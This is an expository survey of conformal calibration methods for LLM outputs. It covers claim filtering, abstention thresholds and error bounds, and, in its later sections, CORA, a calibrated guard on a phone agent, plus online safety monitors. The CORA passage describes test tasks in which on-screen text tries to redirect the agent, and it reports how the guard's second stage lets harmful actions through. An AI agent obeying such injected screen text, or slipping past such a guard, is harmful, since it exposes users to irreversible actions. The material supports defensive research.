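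The improvement still depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. The scores did this less well on the biographies, where the main experiments had to allow up to three false claims per answer to keep a useful amount of text.

### Answers with nothing left

A filter can meet any target by deleting everything, because an empty answer counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine how much this matters in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a language model receives relevant documents along with the question. To isolate the filter's effect, they assume that the document search always succeeds.

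The experiments use the same three collections as Mohri and Hashimoto on a larger scale, with 601 people for the biographies and subsets of about 1,000 questions each for mathematics and search queries. The models come from four open families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss) and range from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano splits the answers into claims and labels them.

The usual measure, the share of answers with no false claim, gives full marks to an empty answer. Chen and colleagues add several others:

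- The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- *Non-vacuous factuality* is the share of non-empty answers with no false claim.
- *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- *Conditional sufficient correctness* is the same share, counted only over questions where the unfiltered answer was already sufficient. It separates the damage done by filtering from the faults of the original answer.

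At strict levels, all of Chen and colleagues' scoring functions kept few of the true claims, and many answers were empty or close to it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports figures for a similar filter on systems that search for documents in up to three rounds. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. With filtering at a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% were fully supported, but only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had anything left in them.

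The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty answers | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: non-empty answers | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target made the answers that users would see more reliable, but on Natural Questions it hardly helped. Raising the target on Natural Questions from 80% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers, and only about 72% of those left were fully supported. The system met its target almost entirely by returning nothing, so a user who takes "95%" to mean that an answer they see has a 5% chance of containing an error would greatly underestimate that chance.

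Some of the loss at 95% comes from the small size of the experiment. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per collection and used 30 for calibration. With so few, the threshold for a 95% target is the largest calibration score, so a single confidently stated false claim can set it. A larger calibration set would make the threshold more stable, but it would not make the scoring function better at detecting false claims.

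### Small models as claim scorers

Much depends on the scores, but Chen and colleagues found that using a larger model to produce them did not consistently improve them. Larger Llama models were better scorers, but among the Qwen3 models, the one with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging five responses helped. Asking the scorer to reason step by step did not reliably help.

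An *entailment model* is a small network trained only to judge whether a passage of text supports a given statement. Using one as the scorer instead of a language model takes less computation. On the biographies, one with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. On mathematics, the language models kept more claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because a step in a calculation can be right even if no sentence in the reference states it.

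Chen and colleagues report a more than hundredfold saving in computation. They estimate a saving of about 29-fold against gpt-oss-20b for a single pass, so the larger figure presumably includes the five responses that the language-model scorers average. Either way, the saving matters because the system has to score every claim in every answer.

Calibration limits the rate of errors as the labeller judges them, and another careful labeller could find a noticeably different rate in the same answers. When two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the biographies, they agreed with each other on 73% of them. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student slightly more often, on about 77%. These results support using GPT-5-nano in place of one human labeller, but they also show how uncertain the labels are.

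### Claims from another model

Reusing somebody else's labelled answers avoids the expensive part of calibration, but those answers may not be exchangeable with the new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating their filter on 50 labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto and applying it to answers from smaller open models. For comparison, they also calibrated it on 50 questions answered by the model they were testing.

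With the borrowed examples, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop was large on mathematics. With 50 examples, a shortfall of a few percentage points could be due to chance in the calibration set. Some entailment scorers still met the target with answers from Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer true claims and were less reliable when Chen and colleagues switched to a Llama model. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer as the deployed system, so recalibrating after retraining means labelling new answers.

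In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote these *distractors* to resemble mistakes the model might make, and kept only those it judged it could have produced itself. The share of correct answers fell sharply as the number of distractors rose. On mathematics it fell sharply even at 10%, because changing a number slightly can make a step false without making it look odd.

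Adding distractors to the calibration answers can restore the guarantee. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating on answers with the same proportion brought the share of correct answers back up to the target, while calibrating with only 10% left it well below. But matching the proportion also left many more answers empty. Convincing false claims receive high scores, so the threshold has to rise above them, which also removes true claims with similar scores.

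These distractors are a harsh test, because an ordinary change in the questions would not select false claims for their plausibility. Still, the result shows that recalibration can restore the guarantee without restoring the usefulness of the output. (Another approach, *CoFact*, keeps adjusting the weight of each calibration example as the questions change.)

### When the right answer is missing

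Filtering can only return a subset of the claims the model made. If the correct answer is not among them, no threshold will produce it. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It correctly evaluated the first and third terms as i, but it also gave i for the second, which is −i, and so reached a total of 3i instead of i. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total. The remaining claims were correct, but the user still had to work out i⁻²⁵ and finish the sum.

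Chen and colleagues' conditional measure shows that this is common. On mathematics and search queries, sufficient correctness was clearly higher when they counted only questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient. In many of the failures, therefore, the original answer was already insufficient, and a filter that removed less would not have prevented them.

A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another, so *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) chooses among whole answers instead of editing one. The system draws 20 answers to each question. Another model scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct, and the product of these scores is the answer's score. For example, five claims at 0.95 each give 0.77. The system discards answers that score below a threshold and picks at random from the rest,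 with "I don't know" always an option. This samples from the model's distribution of answers conditional on a high score, which is a *posterior* distribution.

In the experiments, "I don't know" starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. The system declines to answer 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass the threshold, 18% of the time if ten pass, 69% of the time if only one passes, and always if none passes.

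Calibration uses conformal risk control. For each calibration question and each possible threshold, Emmenegger and colleagues calculate the chance of picking an answer that contains a false claim. This chance can rise as the threshold gets stricter, because a stricter threshold may discard a correct answer and leave a wrong one. The proof requires a quantity that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so they replace the chance at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. They then pick the lowest threshold at which the average of these values is at most α, counting the unseen question as a certain error.

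Whether the guarantee is exact depends on how the deployed system samples. If it draws a fixed number of answers and chooses among them and "I don't know", exactly as in calibration, the error limit holds for a finite calibration set and a finite number of drawn answers. If it uses another method to sample from the model's full range of high-scoring answers, the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning the error rate approaches the limit as the number of answers drawn per calibration question grows. Drawing 20 answers each time takes a lot of compute, and a more efficient sampler may have only the asymptotic guarantee.

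Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method, posterior sampling, with claim filtering on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, filtering very often produced incomplete solutions once the target reached about 60%. With posterior sampling, the solutions the system did return became more likely to be complete as the target rose. Steps in a proof depend on one another, so deleting one often ruins the rest. Posterior sampling avoids this problem by choosing a different proof instead.

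Posterior sampling compared less favourably with claim filtering on biographies. The language model used as a judge rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal, so claim filtering scored higher when refusals were counted. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were fuller but slightly more likely to contain a false claim. Filtering may be better for a reader who wants a few safe facts about a person, while someone who needs a finished solution will probably prefer a method that either gives a complete answer or refuses.

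Sampling more often still can't produce an answer that the model almost never gives, and some kinds of retraining don't remove this limit either. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to follow an instruction about how factual its answer should be. The training examples were answers with just enough low-confidence content removed to reach the requested level. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the tuned model's outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none of the untuned model's, with or without the instruction. The tuned model also gave more information at the same level of factuality. But the training taught it what to leave out, so its answers remained limited by what the original model could produce. The instruction also carried no guarantee, since most outputs at the strictest setting still contained something unverified.

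A system can answer more questions correctly only if it has more information or reasons better before the filter runs. Chen and colleagues found that giving the model relevant documents improved its answers on all three collections. With a Wikipedia page to read, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The smallest Qwen3 model improved greatly on mathematics when it reasoned at length before answering.

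## Choosing which answers to release without review

Claim-by-claim filtering can leave only fragments of an answer. A system can instead keep each answer whole and decide whether a person must check it before it is used. Holding an answer back for review is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act, usually by passing the case to a person. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies this idea to chest X-rays. A fixed model writes a report on each image, and a calibrated rule picks the reports that doctors may use without further checking.

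### Selecting chest X-ray reports

The images come from part of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Gui and colleagues joined an image encoder to GPT-2, a small early language model, and fine-tuned the pair on 43,300 examples. After that, they kept the weights fixed and used only the remaining data.

A generated report counts as good if it agrees with the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 labels. For each report, a program called CheXbert marks each label, such as a collapsed lung, as positive or not.

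A new image has no radiologist's report to compare with, so the system has to predict how good the generated report is. The model writes ten reports per image, and the first is the candidate for release. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the candidate is good, based on measures of how similar the ten reports are to each other. Of the labelled reports, 50% are used to train this predictor, 20% to tune the similarity measures, and 30% as the calibration set.

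Suppose there are n calibration reports and a batch of m new ones, and the user tolerates a share α of bad reports among those released.

1. Score every calibration report and every new report with the quality predictor.
2. For each new report, count the bad calibration reports that score at least as high. Add one and divide by n + 1. The result is the report's *conformal p-value*, which is small when few bad reports looked this good.
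3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. Release the k reports with the smallest p-values.

The last step is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard method from 1995 for running many statistical tests at once.

The p-value works because of the same rank argument as before. Put one new report in a pool with the n calibration reports. For any level t, at most t(n + 1) reports in the pool can be bad and score high enough to get a p-value of t or less. The new report is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the chance that it is bad and gets such a p-value is at most t.

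A batch of m reports therefore contains, on average, at most mt bad reports with p-values up to t. If k reports have p-values that low, mt/k is a cautious estimate of the share of bad ones among them. The Benjamini–Hochberg step releases as many reports as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α. Here is an invented example with 299 calibration reports, 100 new reports and a 10% limit:

| Reports released | Bad calibration reports scoring at least as high as the last one | p-value of the last one | Estimated bad reports released | Estimated share |
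|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.02 | 2 | 5% |
| 50 | 14 | 0.05 | 5 | 10% |
| 60 | 23 | 0.08 | 8 | 13% |

The system releases 50 reports, provided that no longer list meets the limit.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of bad reports among those released, where a batch with no releases counts as zero. Gui and colleagues prove that this rate is at most α for any model and any quality predictor, as long as the new reports are exchangeable with the calibration reports. The guarantee is marginal, so the share of bad reports in a single batch can exceed α.

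Because a batch with no releases counts as having no mistakes, the guarantee can hold even if the model never writes a good report. Every release is then a mistake, and the guarantee means only that the system releases nothing in at least 1 − α of batches. It does not protect a doctor who receives a report from one of the other batches.

A small calibration set can prevent the rule from releasing only a few reports. With 150 calibration reports, the smallest possible p-value is 1/151, so for a batch of 500 and a 5% limit, the rule must release at least 67 reports or none.

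### What the rule released

Over 500 random repetitions, the false discovery rate on the X-ray reports stayed close to the chosen limit. Gui and colleagues plot *power*, the share of good reports that the rule releases, but do not say how many reports were released. About 500 labelled reports gave useful power, and larger sets improved it slightly. *ACS* (2025), a later method, released more of the good reports on the same task by also choosing between several quality predictors, while still controlling the false discovery rate.

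In one published example, the rule required a predicted quality of at least 0.592 to release a report. It held back a report that scored 0.194, which described an enlarged heart where the radiologist had found a normal one. It released a report that scored 0.875, on a patient with clear lungs. That report left out mild wear in the spine that the radiologist had noted, but it matched enough labels to count as good.

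The same method did better on trivia questions. With a 5% limit, it released about half of the acceptable answers from Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, or roughly 190 from a batch of 500, since at least three-quarters of that model's answers were acceptable. With OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong about half the time, the method released almost nothing at the same limit. Gui and colleagues also tried releasing answers when the language model's own estimate that the answer was true was above 95%. This exceeded the 5% limit and released fewer acceptable answers.

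### Good according to whom

The guarantee covers only whether reports pass the 12-of-14 test, and a report can pass and still mislead a doctor. The test allows two mismatches, so a report that misses a collapsed lung but gets everything else right counts as good.

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge 970 generated reports on 97 X-ray studies against the images. A report was admissible if it was correct on every finding the radiologists considered relevant, and 39.4% met this standard. A score based on CheXbert's positive labels showed no positive relationship with these judgements (correlation −0.13, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). This score differs from the 12-of-14 rule, so the result does not directly test Gui and colleagues' criterion, but both use CheXbert and the same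 kind of comparison.

Part of the trouble is that the reference reports can be wrong. The radiologists found 30 of the 97 original, human-written reports inadmissible, so a correct generated report can lose marks for disagreeing with its reference. GREEN, the best of the 14 automatic measures, counts clinically significant errors separately from minor ones. Its correlation with the radiologists' judgements was 0.70, which is high enough to be useful for comparing models but too low for the measure to replace a radiologist.

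Calibrating on expert judgements, as Gui and colleagues themselves suggest, would base the guarantee on the right standard, but it may leave few answers to release. Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated prediction sets of reports on radiologists' judgements, aiming for a 70% chance that each set held at least one admissible report. The only method that produced usable sets in all 100 random splits kept an average of 8.6 of the ten candidate reports.

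### Errors among released answers and among all inputs

As with claim filtering, a system can look much safer if its errors are divided by all the inputs it received. Suppose it has 1,000 questions and releases only the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Errors among all inputs | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
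| 0.50 | 600 | 30 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 10.0% |

At the strictest threshold, people see a wrong answer to only one question in 200, but one in ten of the answers they see is wrong.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, provide guarantees for both the rate over all inputs and the rate among released answers, and extend them to graded losses, such as the number of findings a report gets wrong. They recommend the rate over all inputs when there is a fixed budget for total harm, such as the money a drug company can spend on false leads, and the rate among released answers when each release has to be trustworthy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also prefer the rate among released answers, because users can see whether the system answered.

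Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer to those released, so the error rate among all inputs can only fall or stay the same, as conformal risk control requires. But the error rate among released answers can rise, as it does in the last row of the table, when the higher threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about some kinds of question.

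Conformal Alignment avoids the problem by choosing a new threshold for each batch, and its guarantee holds on average. A help desk that answers questions one at a time needs a single threshold, set in advance, and some assurance about that particular threshold.

### Testing thresholds one at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The engineer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its error rate among released answers is above α. Liu and colleagues used a form of this procedure for their robots.

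Suppose a threshold releases n calibration answers, of which k are wrong. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly the limit, α. With 200 released answers and a limit of 10%, the p-value is 0.03 for 12 errors and 0.14 for 15. If the user accepts a 10% chance of approving an unsafe threshold (δ = 0.1), the threshold passes with 12 errors and fails with 15.

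Testing many thresholds this way makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. One remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of candidates, which makes every test much harder to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues get better results from *fixed sequence testing*. The engineer orders the candidates in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

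This procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the error rate goes up and down as the threshold changes.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every approved threshold has an error rate of at most α. The engineer can deploy whichever one releases the most answers. The proof requires independent draws from one source, not just exchangeability. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none.

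If testing starts at a poorly chosen threshold, it can stop before reaching one that would pass. Suppose the table above shows calibration results and the limit is 10%. Testing starts at the threshold of 0.95, where 5 of 50 answers are wrong, and stops there without approving any threshold. The threshold of 0.80, with 12 errors in 300 answers, would have passed easily. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several thresholds and dividing δ between them. In their image-classification test, they also leave out thresholds that release fewer than 25 calibration images.

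### How many answers a test needs

An engineer can compute an upper bound on the true error rate instead of a p-value, and check that the bound is below α. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simple bound by adding a margin to the observed error rate. In its two-sided form, the margin is √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where log is the natural logarithm and n is the number of released calibration answers.

With 500 released answers, no errors and δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.996/1000), or about 5.5%, which is too large to approve a 5% limit. The one-sided form, which replaces 2/δ with 1/δ, reduces the margin to 4.8%.

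The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound uses the fact that each answer is either right or wrong. If the true error rate were p, the chance of 500 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 10% when p is about 0.46%, which is the bound. It is roughly a twelfth of the two-sided Hoeffding margin. If 10 of the 500 answers were wrong, the exact bound would be about 3.1% and the Hoeffding bound 7.5%.

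Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it ignores how rare the errors are. It has to hold for an error rate near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample, and it applies the same width to an error rate near zero. The difference grows as the limit gets stricter:

| Error limit | Flawless released answers needed, two-sided Hoeffding | Flawless released answers needed, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
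| 10% | 150 | 22 |
| 5% | 600 | 45 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 230 |
| 0.1% | about 1.5 million | 2,302 |

These numbers count only the answers that the threshold releases. A system that releases a tenth of its answers needs about ten times as many calibration questions as one that releases them all, but only the answers it would release need labels.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares the two bounds on seven language models. The system samples ten answers to each question, measures how much their meanings vary, and answers only when the variation is below a threshold. OpenChat-3.5 was wrong on 11.8% of the TriviaQA questions when it answered all of them. With a 5% error limit, no threshold passed the Hoeffding bound (one-sided here) in any of 100 random splits of the data. A threshold passed the exact bound in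 every split, and the system then answered 67% of the questions with an average error rate of 3.9%. With a 10% limit, the choice of bound made little difference, and the system answered 89% of the questions with Hoeffding and 93% with the exact bound.

Dong and Shinnou's proof covers a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided between them. Their published algorithm instead tests every score in the calibration data as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, so the main evidence that it works is the measured error rates, which are mostly below the limit. An exception is Vicuna-13B on a set of common-sense questions, where only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold for the 5% limit, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

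A fully valid test could also produce a result like this. δ limits how often a calibration set leads to an unsafe threshold, but it does not limit the share of approved thresholds that are unsafe. When most calibration sets fail, the few that pass are likely to have passed by luck. A certificate found by trying one model after another therefore warrants less confidence than the stated 90%.

### When no useful threshold exists

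Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, ran this kind of test on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. The six models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting fields into JSON (a structured data format), answering questions and choosing from a list. With error limits from 5% to 20% and δ = 0.1, a threshold passed in 51 combinations with the Hoeffding bound and in 80 (11%) with a betting-based method, which adapts to how variable the errors are.

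JSON extraction succeeded at a 10% error limit with every model, usually with little or no abstention, because the average error was already 3.3%. Kotte notes that these tasks follow templates, which may make them unusually easy. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time, and no threshold passed even at a 20% limit.

The model's accuracy limits how many answers any threshold can release. On average, 196 of every 1,000 NQ Open answers were right. If at most 10% of released answers may be wrong, at least 90% must be right, so the system can release at most 217 answers and must hold back the other 783. In general, if the model's error rate on all inputs, μ, is above the allowed rate, α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs. This minimum assumes a confidence score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

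| Task | Average error without abstention | Least possible abstention at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte treats this minimum as the main reason why so few combinations passed, but the minimum doesn't explain the complete failure on NQ Open. The calibration set there had about 425 right answers per model. A threshold that released only those right answers would have passed even the Hoeffding test at 10%, so the confidence scores must also have ranked too many wrong answers highly.

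The testing procedure probably caused some failures as well. Kotte's tests start with the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration answers, but Hoeffding's bound requires 150 flawless answers for a 10% limit. If the first threshold releases fewer than 150, it fails and testing stops, even if a looser threshold would have passed. A tighter bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues use approved 479 thresholds over five random splits, compared with 261 for Hoeffding's. On test data, six of the 479 and one of the 261 exceeded their limits, and both rates are far below the 10% that δ allows.

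A better bound or confidence score can bring abstention closer to the minimum, but only a model that makes fewer errors can lower the minimum. For names in news text, the minimum fell from 35.6% with the 3-billion-parameter model to 15.6% with the 72-billion-parameter one. Retraining that reduced errors on the task would also lower it.

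## Stopping harmful actions by a software agent

Some of a software agent's actions, such as sending a payment or sharing a private file, are hard to undo. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated threshold to decide which actions an agent may take on a phone. The agent looks at the screen and proposes one tap, swipe or text entry at a time. A second model, the Guardian, estimates the risk of that action, and the phone carries it out only if the estimate is at or below the threshold.

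The Guardian's inputs are the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. The action is included because one screen can contain both a harmless "Cancel" button and an irreversible "Confirm transfer" button. When the Guardian's estimate is too high, a third model, the Diagnostician, recommends stopping the task, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. The user's goal stays fixed, and all three models are supposed to treat text on the screen as information, not as instructions.

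CORA leaves the agent's own weights unchanged, but it does involve training. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter phone model twice, once on 1,588 labelled examples for the Guardian and once on 502 for the Diagnostician. They set the threshold on separate data.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits how often a prediction set misses the correct answer. *Conformal risk control* extends this guarantee to the expected value of any loss that moves in only one direction as a threshold changes. Here the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the phone executes it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lets more actions through, so the loss can only rise or stay the same.

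Suppose there are n labelled calibration actions and the user tolerates a harm rate of α. The engineer chooses the loosest threshold for which

(harmful calibration actions executed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here is an invented example with 999 calibration actions and a 1% limit:

| Threshold | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed | (Harmful + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 780 | 2 | 0.3% |
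| 0.50 | 850 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.62 | 880 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 14 | 1.5% |

The rule allows at most nine harmful executions, so the engineer picks 0.62.

The new action and the 999 calibration actions form a pool of 1,000. At most nine harmful calibration actions lie at or below the threshold, so if the new action is harmful and the phone executes it, it must be among the ten harmful actions in the pool with the lowest risk estimates (or among all the harmful ones, if there are fewer than ten). Exchangeability makes the new action equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those ten is at most 10/1,000, which is the 1% limit.

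The added 1 accounts for the new action. With 50 calibration actions, the left side of the rule is at least 1/51, or about 2%, even if no harmful action gets through. So no threshold meets a 1% limit, and the system has to refer every action to a person.

Without the correction, the engineer could choose the loosest threshold that blocks every harmful calibration action. If the pool of 51 actions nearly always contains some harmful ones, then in nearly one case in 51 the new action is the harmful one with the lowest risk estimate and gets through, so the harm rate is almost twice the limit.

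Losses can also be graded, such as the money an action costs, as long as they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof then compares the chosen threshold with the one the engineer would choose if the new action's loss were also known. That second threshold treats all n + 1 actions alike, so exchangeability limits its expected loss to α. It is never stricter than the threshold in use, whose expected loss must therefore be at most α too. (The proof printed in *CORA* skips this comparison, but its conclusion is correct.)

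### Harm per proposal and harm per execution

Feng and colleagues describe a 1% setting as keeping harmful actions to at most 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. But their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the Guardian holds back. If the agent executes only half of the proposals, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of the executed actions to be harmful.

A stricter threshold can raise the harm per executed action, just as it can raise the error rate among released answers, so the proof above does not cover this measure. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that behave this way.

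### What CORA prevented and what it cost

The main test uses 150 human-written tasks that lead towards harm in 29 phone apps. In a third of them the user asks for something harmful, in another third text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the request is harmless but the agent is liable to make a damaging mistake. Feng and colleagues wrap CORA around a phone agent called AutoGLM and compare the combination with AutoGLM alone, with three simpler safeguards for AutoGLM, and with three other unguarded models.

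| System | Harmful steps executed, share of all steps | Share of steps executed | Harmful share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.5% | 0.34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 43.3% | 0.58% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.6% | 11.82% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.4% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.5% | 7.51% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.5% | 22.59% |
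| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.5% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 5.34% |

The agent guarded by CORA did slightly worse than AutoGLM alone on the measure that CORA's threshold is meant to control. Its advantage was a higher share of steps executed, a share the paper calls the "Goal Achievement Rate". This rate does not measure whether the agent achieved any goal, and executing more steps is not obviously good in tasks that lead towards harm.

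The figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. Under those definitions, the first and last columns use the same count of harmful steps, and the last divides it by a smaller number, so the last should never be lower than the first. But it is lower for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the keyword rules, so small differences between rows mean little. The true rates may also be higher than reported, because an automated judge labelled the steps and, for two of the three kinds of task, was instructed to answer "not harmful" when in doubt.

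A test on 1,075 held-out actions gives clearer evidence about the threshold. With a limit of 5%, calibration chose a threshold of 0.952. The phone executed 90% of the actions, and 2.4% of all proposals were both harmful and executed. When Feng and colleagues stopped fixing the user's goal, the Guardian performed worse, so calibration had to lower the threshold to 0.378 to stay within the limit, and this rate rose to 4.2%.

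The second stage can undo some of this protection. In a separate test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold of 0.952, the phone executed 93.3% of the actions and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit. The Diagnostician probably let through some actions that the Guardian had rejected. The proof covers only actions at or below the threshold, so calibration did not count the harm from those actions. Counting harm from the complete system during calibration would close this gap.

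CORA did not measurably reduce task completion. On 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a public benchmark, AutoGLM finished 6 alone and 8 with CORA, while GPT-5 mini finished 11. Twenty tasks are too few to show that CORA helps or to rule out a moderate loss.

The rate of interruptions depended heavily on the test. On 150 harmless tasks that matched the harmful ones, the Diagnostician stepped in at only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, another public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. A model used as a critic caught 29% of the unsafe cases and flagged 10% of the safe ones. A user whose phone use resembled MobileRisk would probably find CORA's false alarms tiresome.

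### From single actions to whole tasks

A user cares whether a task goes wrong, and a task takes many actions. If each action independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, about 18% of 20-action tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰) would include at least one harmful action.

Dependence between steps can lower this figure to as little as 1% of tasks, if the same few tasks contain all the harm, or raise it to as much as 20%, if no task contains more than one harmful action. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) gives the general bounds: the risk of a whole task is at least the risk of its riskiest step and at most the sum of the risks of all its steps.

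If each task has 20 actions, an engineer who wants a 1% limit per task could calibrate each action to 0.05%. This works however the actions in a task depend on each other, but it needs at least 1,999 calibration actions and can be stricter than necessary. *ToolChain-CRC* instead calibrates on complete tasks, as KnowNo does with robot plans. A 1% limit then needs at least 99 tasks, or 1,980 actions, so the minimum labelling effort is almost the same.

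CORA keeps its limit per action and deals with dependence by splitting the data in blocks. All steps of an episode, and all episodes built from the same template, go into the same part of the data (training, calibration or test). This keeps near-copies of calibration steps out of the test set, where they would make the results look too good. Steps within the calibration set can still depend on each other.

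Counting actions overstates the size of the calibration set when actions from the same task are alike. In an extreme case, 1,000 calibration actions come from 50 tasks, and the 20 actions in each task are all harmful or all harmless, with the same risk estimate. For a 1% limit, the rule allows nine harmful executions. A single harmful task would add 20, so the rule must block every harmful task in the calibration set. But a new task is as likely as any of those 50 to be the harmful one with the lowest risk estimate, in which case the rule could let it run. The true harm rate can therefore reach 1/51, about twice the limit, because the 1,000 actions carry no more information than 50 independent ones would. Actions in real tasks are less alike than this, so the excess over the limit should be smaller.

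Recorded tasks pose another difficulty because blocking an action changes the screens the agent sees next, and recordings of an unguarded agent may not include those screens. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with their robots by running the whole guarded system at every candidate threshold, which takes far more work.

An operator also cannot observe the task-level error rate while the agent is running. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers agents that make a prediction set at each step and ask for help when the set does not contain exactly one label. Its guarantee concerns the share of tasks in which at least one set misses the true label, and nobody knows the true labels during the run. The operator sees only how often the agent asks for help, which does not measure the error rate because a set with two labels may contain the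 true one and a set with one label may be wrong.

### Watching an output as it appears

Language models also generate text step by step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an alarm that can stop an output before it is finished. After every token, reasoning step or reply, a verifier model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the alarm goes off the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. As with KnowNo's plans, the lowest estimate alone determines whether the alarm goes off, and each whole output is one calibration example.

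The monitor can raise a *false alarm* on a safe output or miss an unsafe one. A higher threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses. Schirmer and colleagues mainly limit false alarms, which requires only safe outputs for calibration. They compare two ways of choosing the threshold.

One is conformal risk control, with false alarms in place of harmful executions, and its limit holds on average over calibration sets. The other requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be below the limit, which gives a high-probability guarantee. With 200 safe outputs and a 10% limit, conformal risk control allows 19 false alarms in calibration. An exact binomial bound with 90% confidence allows 14. (Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different bound.)

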